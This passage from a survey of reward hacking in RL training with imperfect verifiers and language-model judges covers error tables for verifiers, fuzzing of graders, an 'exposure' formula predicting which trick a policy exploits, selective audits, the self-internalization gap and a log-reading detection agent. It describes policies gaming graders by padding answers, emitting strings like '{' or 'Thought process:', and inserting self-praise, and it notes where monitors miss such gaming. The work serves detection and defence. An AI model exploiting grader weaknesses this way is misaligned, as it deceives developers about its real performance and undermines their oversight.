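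They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 150 steps with each verifier. Before training, the policy's true reward on new cases was 0.731. Where the last column has two values, they come from separate runs.

| What the verifier does | Selection error | Average score minus true reward | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the true reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
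| Checks whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
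| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The runs had four kinds of outcome. In the first, padding, the policy learned to cite extra features because they can't stop a set from guaranteeing the decision. In one run, the verifier's average score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The recall-only verifier also led to padding.

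The verifier that checked only the stated decision soon gave every answer full marks, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no learning signal. Random misreading weakened the signal, and heavy misreading left the policy worse than before training. The last three verifiers in the table did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly.

The language-model judge's good result is encouraging, but it comes from a single run in which the judge's task was narrow. The judge, a Claude Haiku model, only had to list the features that an explanation cited, and the exact formula did the rest. At the start of that run, it scored the policy's own answers at 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731, although it had been slightly strict on the test explanations. Whether a judge looks generous or strict can therefore depend on which answers it grades.

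Arunkumar and colleagues summarized the loss of true reward, compared with training on the exact reward, as roughly 1.81su for generous verifiers and 0.77su for strict ones, where u is the share of training steps that produced any learning signal. Generous verifiers didn't always do more harm, however. The recall-only verifier and the one that misread 15% of features had nearly the same selection error and caused similar losses, but the recall-only run had a learning signal in only half of its steps.

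The size of the quality loss did not replicate. Training with one verifier had lowered quality by 0.204 and 0.232 in the original runs. The researchers ran it ten more times using different software and hardware, and quality fell every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Selection error thus seems useful for comparing verifiers, but it can't yet be used to predict how much quality a run will lose.

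### Generating wrong answers automatically

Most tasks have no exact reward, but a developer can still create answers that are certainly wrong and test the grader on them. This is a form of *fuzzing*, in which software testers feed a program many automatically generated inputs and look for ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* fuzzes rule-based verifiers for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs. The fuzzer might add a contradictory final answer, change an argument in a tool call, or write a program that prints the expected result without computing it.

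Each generated answer went to two verifiers, one with deliberate bugs and a stricter one. The buggy verifiers accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs. Because the bugs were planted, these rates don't show how common such errors are in real verifiers. At these rates, though, the errors are easy to find. A random search found an accepted wrong answer within two queries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, and within four in all 100.

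Adding one check at a time showed which bugs mattered most. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut accepted wrong answers from 100 of 120 to 28, and stricter number matching removed the rest.

The same test on existing software shows why a false-positive rate isn't enough on its own to judge a grader. Hugging Face's mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without clearly giving it as the final answer. Another checker accepted no wrong answers, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, while Hugging Face's could read 90. A validator for tool calls also accepted no wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of the 80 it received.

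Fuzzing can only find errors that its author thought to generate. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a verifier that its developers tested by altering correct sequences of actions. When they used an early version of the verifier as a training reward, an agent learned to insert strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the verifier's language-model judge. Small changes to a correct answer are unlikely to produce such text. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a style check.

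### Predicting which error a policy will find

A test of the grader alone can't show which of its errors a policy will exploit, because that also depends on what the policy tends to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply the two rates. A trick's *exposure* is the number of rewards it can be expected to earn per training step at the start:

$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,f_+$$

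N is the number of answers per step, p̂ is the share of the policy's answers that consist of the trick, and f₊ is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a trick that makes up 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that makes up only 0.5% of answers has an exposure of 1.2.

The researchers tested 14 kinds of trick answer, including "{" and "Thought process:", in 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that almost never wrote such answers, so in 33 runs they first fine-tuned it to produce each kind at a low rate. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The trick it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. Doubling a trick's exposure roughly halved the time until the policy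 exploited it.

Huang and colleagues' tests found similar weaknesses in their fine-tuned verifier and the original model, but a policy exploited only the fine-tuned verifier. Those tests averaged over many variants of each trick. Lyu and colleagues' tests of exact strings help explain the difference. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

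Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model being trained later switched to a trick that the judge accepted even more often. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, so an audit on easy ones would be misleading.

The method may be less practical for an ordinary policy. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of the tricks, or about one in 9,000. The researchers estimated each trick's frequency from 4,000 answers, which would often include no examples of a trick that rare. They argue that such rare tricks don't matter in runs of 300 steps, but a longer run gives a policy more chances to find them.

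### Checking some answers with a better grader

During training, the most direct warning sign is a gap between the training reward and a grade the policy never trains on, such as Zhou's hidden exact-match check or the panel score used to calculate the exploitation rate. In all four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's reward had stopped improving much earlier, so the training reward did not indicate when to stop.

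A panel check on 300 prompts can reveal only large gaps. If half of the answers are correct, the estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so a 20-point gap would be obvious, but a 3-point gap could be sampling error. The check also won't reveal a problem if the policy has learned to fool the reference judge too.

A stronger grader can also correct the reward during training, even if the developer can run it on only some of the answers. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which answers it should recheck. They started with a policy that already cheated in about a quarter of its answers to programming problems, and rechecked up to a third of the answers that the ordinary test had accepted.

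When checks started with the groups that had the fewest accepted answers, cheating fell close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With random selection, 36% to 52% of answers were still cheats late in training, and the checks cost about twice as much. This happens because GRPO's advantage formula gives the largest advantage to a false positive on a hard prompt.

The size of the penalty for cheating also matters. Suppose one of eight answers is a cheat that passes the ordinary test and gets a reward of 1, while the other seven fail and get 0. Without a stronger check, the cheat's advantage is +2.65. If the stronger check lowers the cheat's reward to 0, all eight rewards are equal and nothing discourages the cheat. If it lowers the reward to −1, the advantage becomes −2.65 and training makes the cheat less likely.

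In a simpler experiment, too, checking only some of the answers lowered accuracy only slightly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy to replace digits according to given rules. The policy reached 97.2% accuracy when a reliable check covered every accepted answer and 95.2% when the check covered a quarter of them. Both studies had a reliable stronger check, which developers who rely on language-model judges usually lack.

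### Length, divergence and variety

Monitoring answer length and divergence from the starting model takes almost no extra work. Either measure would have revealed the collapse to "Thought Process:" in Zhao and colleagues' run, but less extreme exploits can occur at normal answer lengths. In the access-rule experiment, the padded explanations cited more features but became slightly shorter. Answers also became shorter in most of the other runs.

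Longer answers aren't a reliable warning either. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. Divergence from the starting policy is similarly unreliable, because it also increases when the policy learns something useful. *Entropy*, another common statistic, measures how varied the policy's word choices are, but Gupta and Joshi advise against using it to judge whether a run is healthy.

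### The self-internalization gap

For rubric-based training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. A policy usually writes better answers when it can see the rubric, so if training is working, the answers it writes without the rubric should become more like the ones it writes with it.

To measure this, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found these same answers with and without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is

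$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with}}(o)\big],$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of answer o. The gap is normally negative. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, which means that the rubric makes each token about e^0.3 ≈ 1.35 times as likely. As the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, the gap moves towards zero.

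Within each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. High correlations would be expected here, since any two measures that improve through most of a run will be strongly correlated. A harder test is whether the gap stops improving when the panel's reward does. With the weak judges, the gap leveled off or reversed partway through training, and in every run it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward.

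A developer could therefore stop training when the gap peaks. In the weak-judge medical runs with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, this rule would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The benefit was small because the panel's reward mostly leveled off instead of collapsing.

The gap is informative only if the answers written with the rubric in view stay good, since it could also close because they got worse. The panel's scores for these answers remained stable in both weak-judge runs, at 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science. But the method can't detect a flaw in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy.

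### An agent that reads training logs

A language model can also search the training log for exploits. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had exploited a planted bias. The agent saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step, but not the separate scores that would have revealed the bias. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the policy was exploiting, measured how often that feature appeared, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

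The table compares its estimates with those of a simpler monitor that examined three answers at each of 16 steps and considered each step separately. The range shows how the reference onset varies with the thresholds.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
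| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| HealthBench | Well-wishing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

Four of the agent's estimates were within the range, and the other two were five and six steps early. Each search cost about five cents. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected the hacking in all six runs but was less accurate about when it began. Showing the simple monitor the scores did not help. Comparing answers across steps seems to matter more, since a cheerful closing line looks harmless until it appears in almost every answer.

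The agent's diagnoses were less reliable than its dates. In the HealthBench run that rewarded well-wishing phrases, it instead reported padding with comments about the answer itself. With a different underlying model, it described self-praise as a formatting template. A developer who acted on these descriptions might try to fix the wrong problem.

The agent was also scored only on runs that contained hacking, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. It had the complete log, including late answers where the exploit was obvious, so it might do worse during a run. Each run had a single planted bias that left clear traces in the text. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of cheating by coding agents in which comparing ten attempts at once raised a detector's macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.63. On subtler tricks that depended on meaning, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4.

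### What a training report should say about its grader

Studies often say too little about their graders for others to interpret the results. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol, whose main items are:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The grader's version and how it extracts answers | Extraction alone can change scores on MATH by up to 10 points |
| Both error rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training | Errors can become more common as the policy changes |
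| Results of deliberate attempts to fool a model grader | Ordinary answers rarely contain the tricks that training can find |
| The true reward beside the training reward | A rising training reward can hide a decline |
| A separate evaluation grader, identified by name | The same method can score differently with different graders |
| The best and the final checkpoint | The best one can hide a later collapse |
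| Several random seeds | The same set-up can collapse in one run and not in another |
| More than one model family | Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards |

They also recommend reporting results for individual problems, because an average can hide losses. In one study they cite, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

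Measuring the false-positive rate at the end of training takes many labeled answers, because the rate is calculated only from wrong answers and the policy may produce few of them. If a policy is right on 95% of 1,000 checked answers, only 50 can be used to estimate the rate. A measured rate of 20% would then have a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the number of wrong answers is worth reporting along with the rate.
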